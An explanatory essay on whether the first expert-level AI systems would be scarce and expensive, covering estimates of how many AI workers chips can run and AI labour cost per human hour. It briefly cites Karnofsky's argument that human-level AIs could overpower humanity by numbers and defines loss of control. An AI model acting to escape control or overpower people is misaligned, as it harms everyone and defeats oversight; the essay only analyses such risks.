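# How the risks from AI change when the first expert-level AI workers are few and expensive

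## The question and what is needed to answer it

An AI system is expert-level if it can do a skilled professional's work in at least one field about as well as the professional. Copying such a system costs almost nothing, but the most capable AI models need a great deal of computing power to run. The first expert-level systems may need so much that only a limited number can run at once, at a high price. The question is whether that scarcity would change the risks from AI, and in which direction.

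Suppose a company finishes the first expert-level model and can run 10,000 instances of it (an instance, or copy, is one running process of the model), each costing more than the human specialist whose work it does. These would add the equivalent of one large research organisation's staff. Only a rich company or a government could afford them, and every copy assigned to one job would be unavailable for others. If the same company could instead run 100 million copies at a few dollars a day each, anyone with a hundred dollars could hire a few dozen experts for the day, even though the model might be no more capable.

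The question in its present form comes from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that if progress comes from using more computing power each time a model runs, the first human-level systems will be fewer and more expensive than earlier trends suggested. He thought they might even cost more at first than the human labour they match.

### Why running costs limit the number of copies

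A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To train one, a developer runs trillions of tokens of text through a large cluster of chips, which adjust a long list of numbers until the model predicts that text well. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The computation used to produce the weights is called training compute, and the developer needs to do it only once.

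Using the model takes further computation, called inference compute. The chips must run a calculation through the weights again for each new token. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay for this by the token, both for the material they send and for the response, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains.

Ord puts the two kinds of spending into one rough formula, which leaves out constant factors:

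total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens used in pre-training, the main stage of training. Post-training is the later stage, in which the developer refines the model. The last term is the compute used to run the model after training, where d is the number of times people use it and I is the number of tokens it generates each time. For a model of the GPT-4 class, Ord takes N to be about a trillion, D ten trillion and I a thousand. With those figures, running the model takes more compute than pre-training once people have used it ten billion times, which commercial models usually exceed.

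Only the last term matters for the number of copies. A given stock of chips can do a fixed amount of calculation per second, and each running copy uses an amount that grows with the model's size and the speed at which it produces tokens. The number of copies that can run at once is the chips' total calculation per second divided by the amount each copy uses.

The amount of work those copies do depends on how long each one takes over a task. Since 2024 developers have improved results through inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on each task, for instance by having the model reason at length before it answers. If every copy reasons a hundred times longer over each job, the same number of copies completes a hundredth as many jobs in a day. The human-equivalent AI worker is therefore a better unit of labour than the copy. It is the amount of running AI that does as much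 work in a day as one human professional. One copy may amount to several such workers if it is quick, or to a small fraction of one if the job takes many attempts.

Ord applies this to the day a new model is ready, when the chips that trained it become free to run it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. If the model's ability depends on using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

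The size of the effect depends on whether a developer improves its system through pre-training or inference. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Suppose two developers each want the improvement that a hundredfold increase in pre-training would bring. The first scales up pre-training, using the standard method of splitting the increase evenly between a larger model and more data, so its new model has ten times as many weights and costs ten times as much to run. The second keeps its old model and, by Ord's rule, has it generate about 700 times as many tokens per task. The two systems are now equally able, but each chip at the first company does about 70 times as much expert work as a chip at the second. The first company also needed a far larger cluster for training, which it can then use to run the model. This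 widens the gap in total labour to a factor of about 7,000 if the two developers' training runs took equally long.

The studies behind Ord's rule give exchange rates from 0.5 to 1, so the factor of 70 could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Ord warns against relying on the formula too heavily. Many methods of inference scaling also stop improving results beyond some point, even with more spending. A developer can also use the extra inference during training, by having a slow and expensive version of a model produce examples that train the next model to reach the same answers quickly. The next model would then be cheap to run, and the scarcity would largely disappear. Ord treats this as a separate scenario and thinks it unclear whether repeated rounds of it would work for language models.

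Inference scaling also makes the scarcity of AI workers depend on the task as much as on the model. A user can spend a thousand times as much on a deep mathematical problem as on an easy letter. The same model can therefore supply many cheap AI workers for clerical tasks but only a few, very expensive ones for hard mathematics.

### Scarcity from short supply and scarcity by choice

Compute-limited scarcity exists when few instances run because chips are short or each instance costs too much. Chosen scarcity exists when few people may use a model because its developer or a government restricts access. The public can't use the expert-level system in either case, but the two situations are very different for the company that built it. A company that is short of chips also lacks them for its own research and has to decide which projects go without. A company that keeps a model to itself when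 it is cheap to run can run as many copies as its chips allow, while its rivals and critics have none.

Anthropic may be a current example of the second situation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the investigators learned of three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A company might hold such a model back out of caution or for commercial advantage. It might also lack the chips to serve the public, in which case the scarcity is partly physical.

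The two kinds of scarcity also end differently. Compute-limited scarcity eases as factories make more chips and engineers find cheaper ways to run a model. Until then it limits everyone, including a thief who has stolen the weights. Chosen scarcity can end suddenly, through a release or a theft. An argument that holds for one kind can easily fail for the other, so "only a few people have it" is too vague a premise to support much.

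### What "balance of risks" means

Three dangers dominate discussion of expert-level AI. Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Misuse means people use AI to do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making weapons. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. AI workers can also help reduce these dangers, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do or by testing other AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

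The balance of risks is how large the three dangers are relative to each other and to that protective use. A single total would leave out too much. If scarcity halved the danger from misuse and doubled the danger from a small group seizing power, the total might barely change, even though the sensible policy would change a good deal.

Scarcity may lower some risks while raising others. Ord points out that a thief who steals the weights of an expensive model still has to pay to run it, which makes the theft less valuable. He also points out that people with more money get better answers when results depend on how much inference a user can afford. This may well raise a different risk, since it favours those who are already rich. Scarcity also has mixed effects on safety research. Ord suggests that researchers could study the first human-level systems, and show them to world leaders, before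 such systems are common enough to transform society. But those researchers would have few AI assistants, because everyone else would be competing for the same copies.

Judging the risks first requires estimates of the number of AI workers, their cost relative to human wages, and the length of the scarcity period (the time between the first expert-level instance and the point at which such instances are cheap and plentiful). For example, having only ten thousand expensive AI experts for three years would give governments time to pass laws and rivals time to catch up, whereas a scarcity period of three weeks would matter little.

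### How capable AI is now

How close AI is to expert level depends heavily on the kind of work. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the AI's fitted chance of success is one half.

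METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

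That figure is easy to misread, because a horizon of a working week measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the AI usually needs much less time. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR reports that on tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from professionals who, like new employees, had no prior context for each task.

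Work inside AI companies is messier, and the results there are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at a little over two hours, far short of a working week. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, the investor Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length is about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates in METR's style would imply lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

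Naam is right that the gap is large, but part of it exists because OpenAI's staff know their own projects. METR had estimated that someone who knows a field well may finish a task up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also extrapolated from general capability scores. Still, an AI worker that is reliable only on 15-minute tasks needs a supervisor, and any estimate of what an AI expert costs should include the supervisor's time.

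AI performance is uneven even within a single occupation. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its office. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

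Models lag most in judgment. METR asked models to design tests of AI ability that its researchers could use, and had staff grade the results. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year before.

AI will therefore reach expert level at different times in different fields, and each field will have its own period of scarcity. AI workers may already be able to monitor a training run to an expert standard when none can plan a good research programme at any price. The order in which fields reach expert level is partly predictable. Ord observes that extra inference helps most where a solution is objectively verifiable, as in much of mathematics and programming. A rich buyer can reach expert level early in those fields by paying for more computation, but the design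 of safety tests is probably not one of them.

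## Estimating how many expert-level AI workers can run at first

The division that gives the number of running copies works for human-equivalent workers too. Stewart Hunter and Taylor, who worked on the question in 2024 for a course on AI governance, write it roughly like this:

number of AI workers = compute available ÷ compute needed to run one worker

Researchers usually express both terms in FLOP per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. The calculation is simple, but published estimates range from tens of thousands to billions of workers because their inputs differ widely.

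### Whose chips, and what share of them

The world's AI chips together have the computing power of around 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock of chips at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in October 2025. An estimate of how many AI workers can run will therefore be nearly twenty times as high if it is based on the world's chips rather than on those of a single leading developer.

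When a developer first finishes a model, nobody else can run it, so the developer's own chips are the better basis for a first count. Stewart Hunter and Taylor also doubt that the developer could get many more chips quickly, because its rivals would compete for them and a government that owned such a model would probably keep it on its own machines. Others expect the developer to outbid everyone for rented chips, which would soon make the world figure the relevant one.

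A developer also needs chips to train its next model and run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models in 2025. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) puts the share at a quarter in 2024 and at least half now. It adds that the companies dislike this trend because they expect the models they sell today to look poor within a year and want the chips to build the successors.

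Many estimates assume that the whole training cluster switches to running the new model as soon as it exists, which would mean stopping training on that cluster. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most work on explosive growth leaves out the constraints of running an AI lab, and this assumption looks like an example. Still, it probably changes the answer by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the disagreement over how much compute one worker needs.

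### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, worked through an example in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023). He started from an outside estimate that GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and assumed that the training lasted about four months. With 115 days as the length of the run, the steps are:

3 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 115 days ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

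3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second ÷ 10¹² FLOP per token ≈ 3 million tokens per second

3 million tokens per second ÷ 10 tokens per second per worker ≈ 300,000 workers

The 10¹² in the middle line is roughly the number of FLOP needed to generate one token. A standard rule for training a model efficiently is to use about 20 tokens of text per weight, which implies about 500 billion weights for a model with GPT-4's training compute. Generating one token takes about two FLOP per weight. The ten tokens per second are meant to cover everything a person thinks, says and writes in a second.

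Davidson was counting how many tasks GPT-4 could work on at once, though he did not think it was an expert. He reserved the term "expert-human level" for an AI whose every token is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. He acknowledged that many weaker AIs might produce expert-level work by thinking for much longer than a person would, but he did not count this as expert-level AI. His method therefore excludes the kind of system that would make AI workers scarce.

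The size of the model drops out of Davidson's calculation, which is easy to miss. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token and running takes about two, so a cluster can generate roughly three times as many tokens per second as it read during training, however large the model is. By the same rule GPT-4 read about ten trillion tokens in ten million seconds. That is a million a second, and three times that is Davidson's three million. (The true figure is probably lower, because chips tend to work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one.)

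The number of workers therefore grows with the amount of training text. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the weights and ten times the data of GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would increase both tenfold again, which raised his estimate from 300,000 parallel tasks to tens of millions. If GPT-6 matched an average OpenAI researcher, he wrote, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions. But the web can't supply a hundred times GPT-4's data. Ord notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the unused text on the indexed web is about 30 times the amount used to pre-train a GPT-4-level model, and that much of it is of poor quality. Text written by other models may fill the gap, but we can't assume that Davidson's simple extrapolation will hold.

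### Why other early estimates are higher

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that human-level AIs might be able to overpower humanity through numbers alone. He assumed that the first such system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used to train it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

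By the same measure, Davidson's GPT-4 cluster supports only about 95,000 workers for a year. Karnofsky's total is higher, even though each of his workers needs ten times as much compute as one of Davidson's, because he imagined a training run 33,000 times the size of GPT-4's. He also assumed that running each worker takes a tenth of the compute given by the central estimate in his source, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which draws on estimates of how much computation the human brain does. The central estimate would have given him 30 million copies.

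Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed that the cost of running a model stays flat from one generation to the next, whereas Davidson had assumed it rises tenfold. OpenAI's price per token had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so Aschenbrenner expected efficiency gains to keep offsetting the growth in model size. He also assumed that matching a person takes fewer tokens, putting a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, while Davidson allowed 600.

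Dario Amodei's estimate of "millions" (2024) depends mostly on speed. He assumed that a training cluster of the size companies were planning for about 2027 would be used entirely to run the model, and that each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at those speeds would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

However, running AIs faster means running fewer of them, because a cluster produces a limited number of tokens per second. As Davidson observed, the same chips could run ten million AIs at human speed, a million at ten times that speed or 100,000 at a hundred times. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed therefore makes sense only if the chips can run that many copies at that speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, counts copies this way. It projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end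 of 2027, using only 6% of its compute. That would equal 50 million workers at human speed, or several hundred million if the company used all its chips.

### The physical cost of a copy

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expected that making many copies of an AI would be hard, and objected to the common idea that anyone can clone one as often as they like. He wrote that the models of the time already needed dozens of chips just to store their weights, and that future ones would need more.

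Davidson conceded that OpenAI did not have the memory to hold 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's weights. But a chip that has loaded the weights can apply them to many pieces of text in the same pass, so hundreds of workers can share one set. According to Epoch AI, training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, and running one instance of it takes a few dozen. A cluster of 30,000 chips, with 30 chips per instance, can hold 1,000 sets of weights, so each set would have to serve 300 workers to reach Davidson's total.

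The workers can't share their context. While a model works, it stores intermediate results for everything it has read so far in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Each job needs its own cache, which gets very large for AI agents that work on long projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use are text they have already read. Rereading takes little calculation but a lot of memory. Barak was therefore right that memory limits the number of copies, although today the KV caches limit it as much as the weights do.

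For this reason, a count based only on FLOP can be wrong. Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Extrapolating from computing power would have missed nearly half of the capacity at the end of that year.

### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

Epoch AI made the most careful estimate for a real company in October 2025, when it studied OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5. Epoch AI first used two methods to work out how many tokens OpenAI generated in a day.

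One way to estimate how many tokens OpenAI produces a day is to start from its chips. It had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day at a realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other way is to start from usage. ChatGPT was handling about four billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside developers, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

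Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output of 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers, assuming a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid relying on this assumption, Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that METR has timed people on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A full workday would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's daily output would be worth 2.4 to 24 million workers.

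Combining both conversions gives a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An interval this wide is probably reasonable, because the number of tokens needed to match a person's work depends on the task. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to represent a human translator's thinking.

The table applies the different yardsticks to the same output, the three million tokens per second of Davidson's GPT-4 cluster.

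| Yardstick for one worker | Tokens per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: inner monologue | 1.7 | 1,800,000 |
| Epoch AI: speed of human thought | 8.3 | 360,000 |
| Davidson: thought, speech and writing | 10 | 300,000 |
| Barak: thought plus repeated attempts | 28–280 | 11,000–110,000 |
| Epoch AI: GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 28–280 | 11,000–110,000 |

Barak began with the speed of speech, about 10,000 tokens an hour. He raised the figure to between 100,000 and a million because a worker thinks more than it says, and because a reliable system might have to make 10 to 100 attempts and pick the best. Three years later, GPT-5 used exactly that many tokens for an hour of human work. But Barak was much too pessimistic about size. He expected human-level systems to need 10 to 100 trillion weights, whereas Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion for each token.

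Epoch AI also made an estimate by comparing the chips' computing power with that of human brains. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's chips for running models match about 100,000 brains, roughly 70 times fewer than the median of 7 million. The token method is better evidence because it starts from work that a language model has done. But the brain figure is a useful warning that GPT-5 may use so little computation partly because it does only the easier portion of what people do.

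### The count in 2026

Li and Bye (2026) give a newer, worldwide estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They use the shipments of high-bandwidth memory projected for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many top-end AI chips manufacturers could build, because this memory limits how many the industry can make. They estimate that those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. Li and Bye caution that the chips may come into use late if data centres aren't ready.

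Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time for the most capable models. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, or at most a tenth each on average. A developer with a tenth of the new chips that used half of them to run models could keep between 1.7 and 8.6 million agents running. Many of these agents, at today's level of ability, could not do an expert's job. But the estimate indicates how many expert-level agents the hardware could support if an expert-level model arrives in the next year or so and needs no more compute to run than current models.

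### How inference scaling cuts the number

That last condition may well fail if the first expert-level systems get their ability from long reasoning. Ord's hundredfold increase in inference would cut Epoch AI's task-based estimate from 2.4 to 24 million workers down to 24,000 to 240,000, or 2 to 20 H100s per worker. The developer with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's projection would have 17,000 to 86,000 agents.

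The hundredfold figure is less certain. Ord wrote in early 2025 and was comparing reasoning models with GPT-4, which answered straight away. Epoch AI's range already includes the tokens GPT-5 uses to reason at length. An expert-level system would have to use 80 to 800 million tokens per human workday to cut that range by another factor of 100. A forum post on electricity use, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, proposes watching whether systems stay within the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per workday. At 20 million, OpenAI's output in 2025 would still have been equivalent to that of about 950,000 workers.

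Some multipliers are much larger. Ord mentions a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. If every task needed 10,000 times what GPT-5 used, the task-based range would shrink to between 240 and 2,400 workers. That would be few, but only the hardest problems would need that much compute.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor build the same idea into their formula with a term they call capabilities per token. It measures how much a model gets done with one token compared with a human expert. At a value of 1 the two are equal. At 0.001, the model has to work through 1,000 tokens for each one the human would need, perhaps because it makes mistakes that it later has to correct. Unfortunately they print the term below the division line, next to the compute per worker. Dividing by 0.001 would make the population a thousand times larger,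 which is the reverse of what they mean. The term should multiply the result:

number of AI workers = compute available × capabilities per token ÷ compute per worker

Here compute per worker is the amount needed to match a person's output token for token. Ord's hundredfold increase corresponds to a value of 0.01.

They fill in the rest of the formula in several ways. For 2030, they use Epoch AI's estimate of the largest possible training run, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Completing that run in 100 days would take a cluster capable of 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second. Dividing by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain gives 23 million workers. They also estimate how many tokens a leading developer's chips could produce with a model 100 times the size of GPT-4, which at human reading speed gives about 49 million workers. If they instead assume that the compute needed to run a model stays flat while total compute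 grows, the result is over 6 billion workers, even at a demanding ten words per second each.

They conclude that the first population of human-level AIs will probably be somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving figures near the upper end. Those high figures depend heavily on the assumption that each AI token is worth as much as a human one. If capabilities per token are only 0.001 of the human level, the estimate of 23 million falls to 23,000 and the estimate of 49 million falls to 49,000. The range therefore mostly reflects different opinions about this one term, which nobody has measured for a system that does expert work across a whole profession.

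### More chips also make each chip more productive

A developer can avoid some of the scarcity by training more. Because training is a one-off cost, as Epoch AI explains, a company can afford to spend heavily on it if this makes every copy cheaper to use. Epoch AI describes the total output as

output ∝ I × Tᶜ

where I is the compute for running the model and T the compute for training it. The exponent c is the exchange rate between them: ten times the training compute lets the developer do the same work with 10ᶜ times less inference. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Ord's rule of thumb gives about 0.9 once one allows for the higher running cost of a bigger model.

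With c at 1, a company that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it has twice the compute for running workers and each worker needs half as much. By the same logic, a rival with half the chips would have only a quarter of the workers, so scarcity would leave the second-placed developer further behind in workers than in chips.

The exchange works over a few factors of ten at most, and beyond some point more training no longer makes a model better at a given job. Epoch AI also leaves out how extra output affects prices. The formula is a reasonable guide to what a developer gains from its next doubling or two, but a poor guide to the distant future.

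### Common errors

A chatbot user takes far fewer tokens than an AI worker would, so counting users as workers, as people sometimes do, gives too high a number. By Epoch AI's figures, a ChatGPT message takes about 4,000 tokens, so someone who sends ten in a day uses 40,000. A human workday's worth of GPT-5 is 800,000 to 8 million tokens, the same as 20 to 200 such users. Token totals for agents can also mislead, because much of the total is text being reread. Tom's Hardware reports OpenRouter figures of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents, but if 85% of these are old text, only about 1.1 trillion are new.

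Another error is to count one AI agent as one full-time worker. An AI can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that works at human speed and never stops does the work of 4.2 people. At that rate, the 33 to 171 million agents in the 2026 estimate equal about 140 to 720 million full-time workers. Comparing a 24-hour day with an eight-hour one similarly turns Davidson's 300,000 into 900,000.

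It is just as easy to make this correction twice by mistake. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million already includes it, because the calculation divides a full day's tokens by the number a person gets through in eight hours. Once the brain-based figure of 100,000 is corrected in the same way, the gap between the two estimates is closer to 20-fold than 70-fold.

These numbers count AI workers only for tasks the models can do, so the most serious error is to read any of them as the number of jobs AI could take over. Epoch AI states that OpenAI could not do the work of 7 million employees in 2025, because people can do many things that the models can't do with any amount of inference. METR found no model's work good enough to use for designing tests of AI ability, so the number of AI workers for that task was still zero in late 2026, even though there were enough chips to run millions.

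## Comparing the cost of AI expert work with human wages

An employer will give an ordinary job to an AI worker only if it costs less than paying a person. If the first expert-level systems cost more than people, companies will save them for a few special jobs, even if their chips could run many copies. AI companies charge by the token, so comparing the two costs requires converting token prices into an hourly price for AI labour.

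### How to price an hour of AI work

To compare an AI's cost with human wages, its bill for a task must be divided by the hours a human specialist would take to do it. If a task takes a specialist eight hours and the AI uses $40 of inference on it, the AI's labour costs $5 per human hour. Dividing by the AI's own running time, which might be only twenty minutes, would make it look far too expensive.

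This assumes that the AI succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) allows for failure by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. An AI that costs $40 per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs $80 per success, or $10 per human hour. METR (2026) notes that this is the expected cost of retrying until the answer is right, if the attempts are independent.

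Someone also has to find out which attempts succeeded. A computer can check a formal proof for almost nothing, but a lawyer has to read a legal memo, including the bad ones. GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, has cost measures that include expert review and the human work of redoing what the model got wrong. With checking included, the price is:

cost per human hour = (inference per attempt + checking per attempt) ÷ (chance of success × hours a specialist needs)

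### Ord's reading of METR's data

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord looked for a trend in the hourly cost. He pointed out that over seven years models had become 4,000 times larger and had come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains had offset some of the resulting increase in cost, but nobody seemed to know how much. If costs were growing faster than the length of the tasks, METR's time horizons would increasingly describe what AI can do regardless of cost.

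METR had no simple cost figures to give Ord. It runs each model until more computation stops improving the results, and sometimes far longer, so its total spending can be many times what the result required. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task, both on logarithmic scales, with a separate line for human engineers.

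On a chart like this, all points with the same hourly cost lie on one diagonal line. For each model, Ord found the cheapest diagonal that still touched the curve. They touch at the model's "sweet spot", where its labour costs least per human hour. Beyond that point, each extra dollar lengthens the horizon by less. He also marked a saturation point, where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot and a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by 1%.

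Human engineers cost about $120 an hour on the chart. The cheapest AI labour cost 40 cents an hour, from Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 at their most cost-effective. But the models became much more expensive as they approached the limit of their abilities.

| Model | Lower cost per human hour | Higher cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of final plateau) |
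| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (full horizon of 1.5 hours) |

By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. These prices are also per attempt. o3 fails half the time on tasks at its full horizon, so each success would cost $700 per human hour, not including the cost of checking it.

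Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially at the frontier. If that continued, models would be impractically expensive when they first reached a given horizon, and practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covered only a few models. METR seemed to have based its price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models on the older o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive. Some models gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, which distorted the curves. Ord also didn't plot cost against release date or calculate a trend line, so he had found only that more capable models cost more per hour, not that the cost was rising over time. In *The Scaling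 Series Discussion Thread*, he later described the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Cost as a share of the human wage

Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that AI labour gets more expensive only if its cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. A growing bill per task is often taken as a sign that AI is becoming unaffordable, but it may only mean that AI is doing longer tasks. An engineer also charges eight times as much for an eight-hour day as for an hour.

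Ord had already divided by human hours, so this alone doesn't refute him. A follow-up on Redwood Research's blog poses a more serious challenge. It used METR's records to calculate the inference cost of each task. When recent models succeeded at tasks close to their 50% horizon, inference cost roughly 3% of what a person would have cost. That share had not risen from one leading model to the next.

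The two results differ so much because they treat long tasks differently. A model's horizon depends on its whole record, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, and those successes appear on METR's chart only once the budget is big enough to pay for them. Ord was therefore dividing a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

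In practice a customer probably pays closer to the 3%, but that figure is too low as a general price for AI labour because it leaves out checking and failed attempts, and because models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length. Counting the failures made some reasoning models look more expensive, but there was still no upward trend. Even when the follow-up ignored every success that cost more than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months, roughly as fast as with no limit. That is hard to explain if high spending drove the progress.

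Ord's claim about diminishing returns is better supported. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then let agents work on the same problem and estimated that people became better value at a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them.

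Test runs on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but experimental work always involves some costs of this kind, and cheaper tokens don't reduce them.

### How fast prices are falling

All the models in Ord's chart were state of the art when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart therefore misses how quickly the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls afterwards. The price falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer words, and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the saving was about threefold in eight months, or fivefold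 a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The decline might slow, because very small models may never make good agents. The measured decline may also overstate the real one, because models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

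This is compatible with Ord's claim, since the price of any given ability can fall while the price of the best available ability rises. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study first released in November 2025, found both. They collected old token prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Multiplying these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark gave the cost of running it. They then fitted an equation to the results:

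log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)

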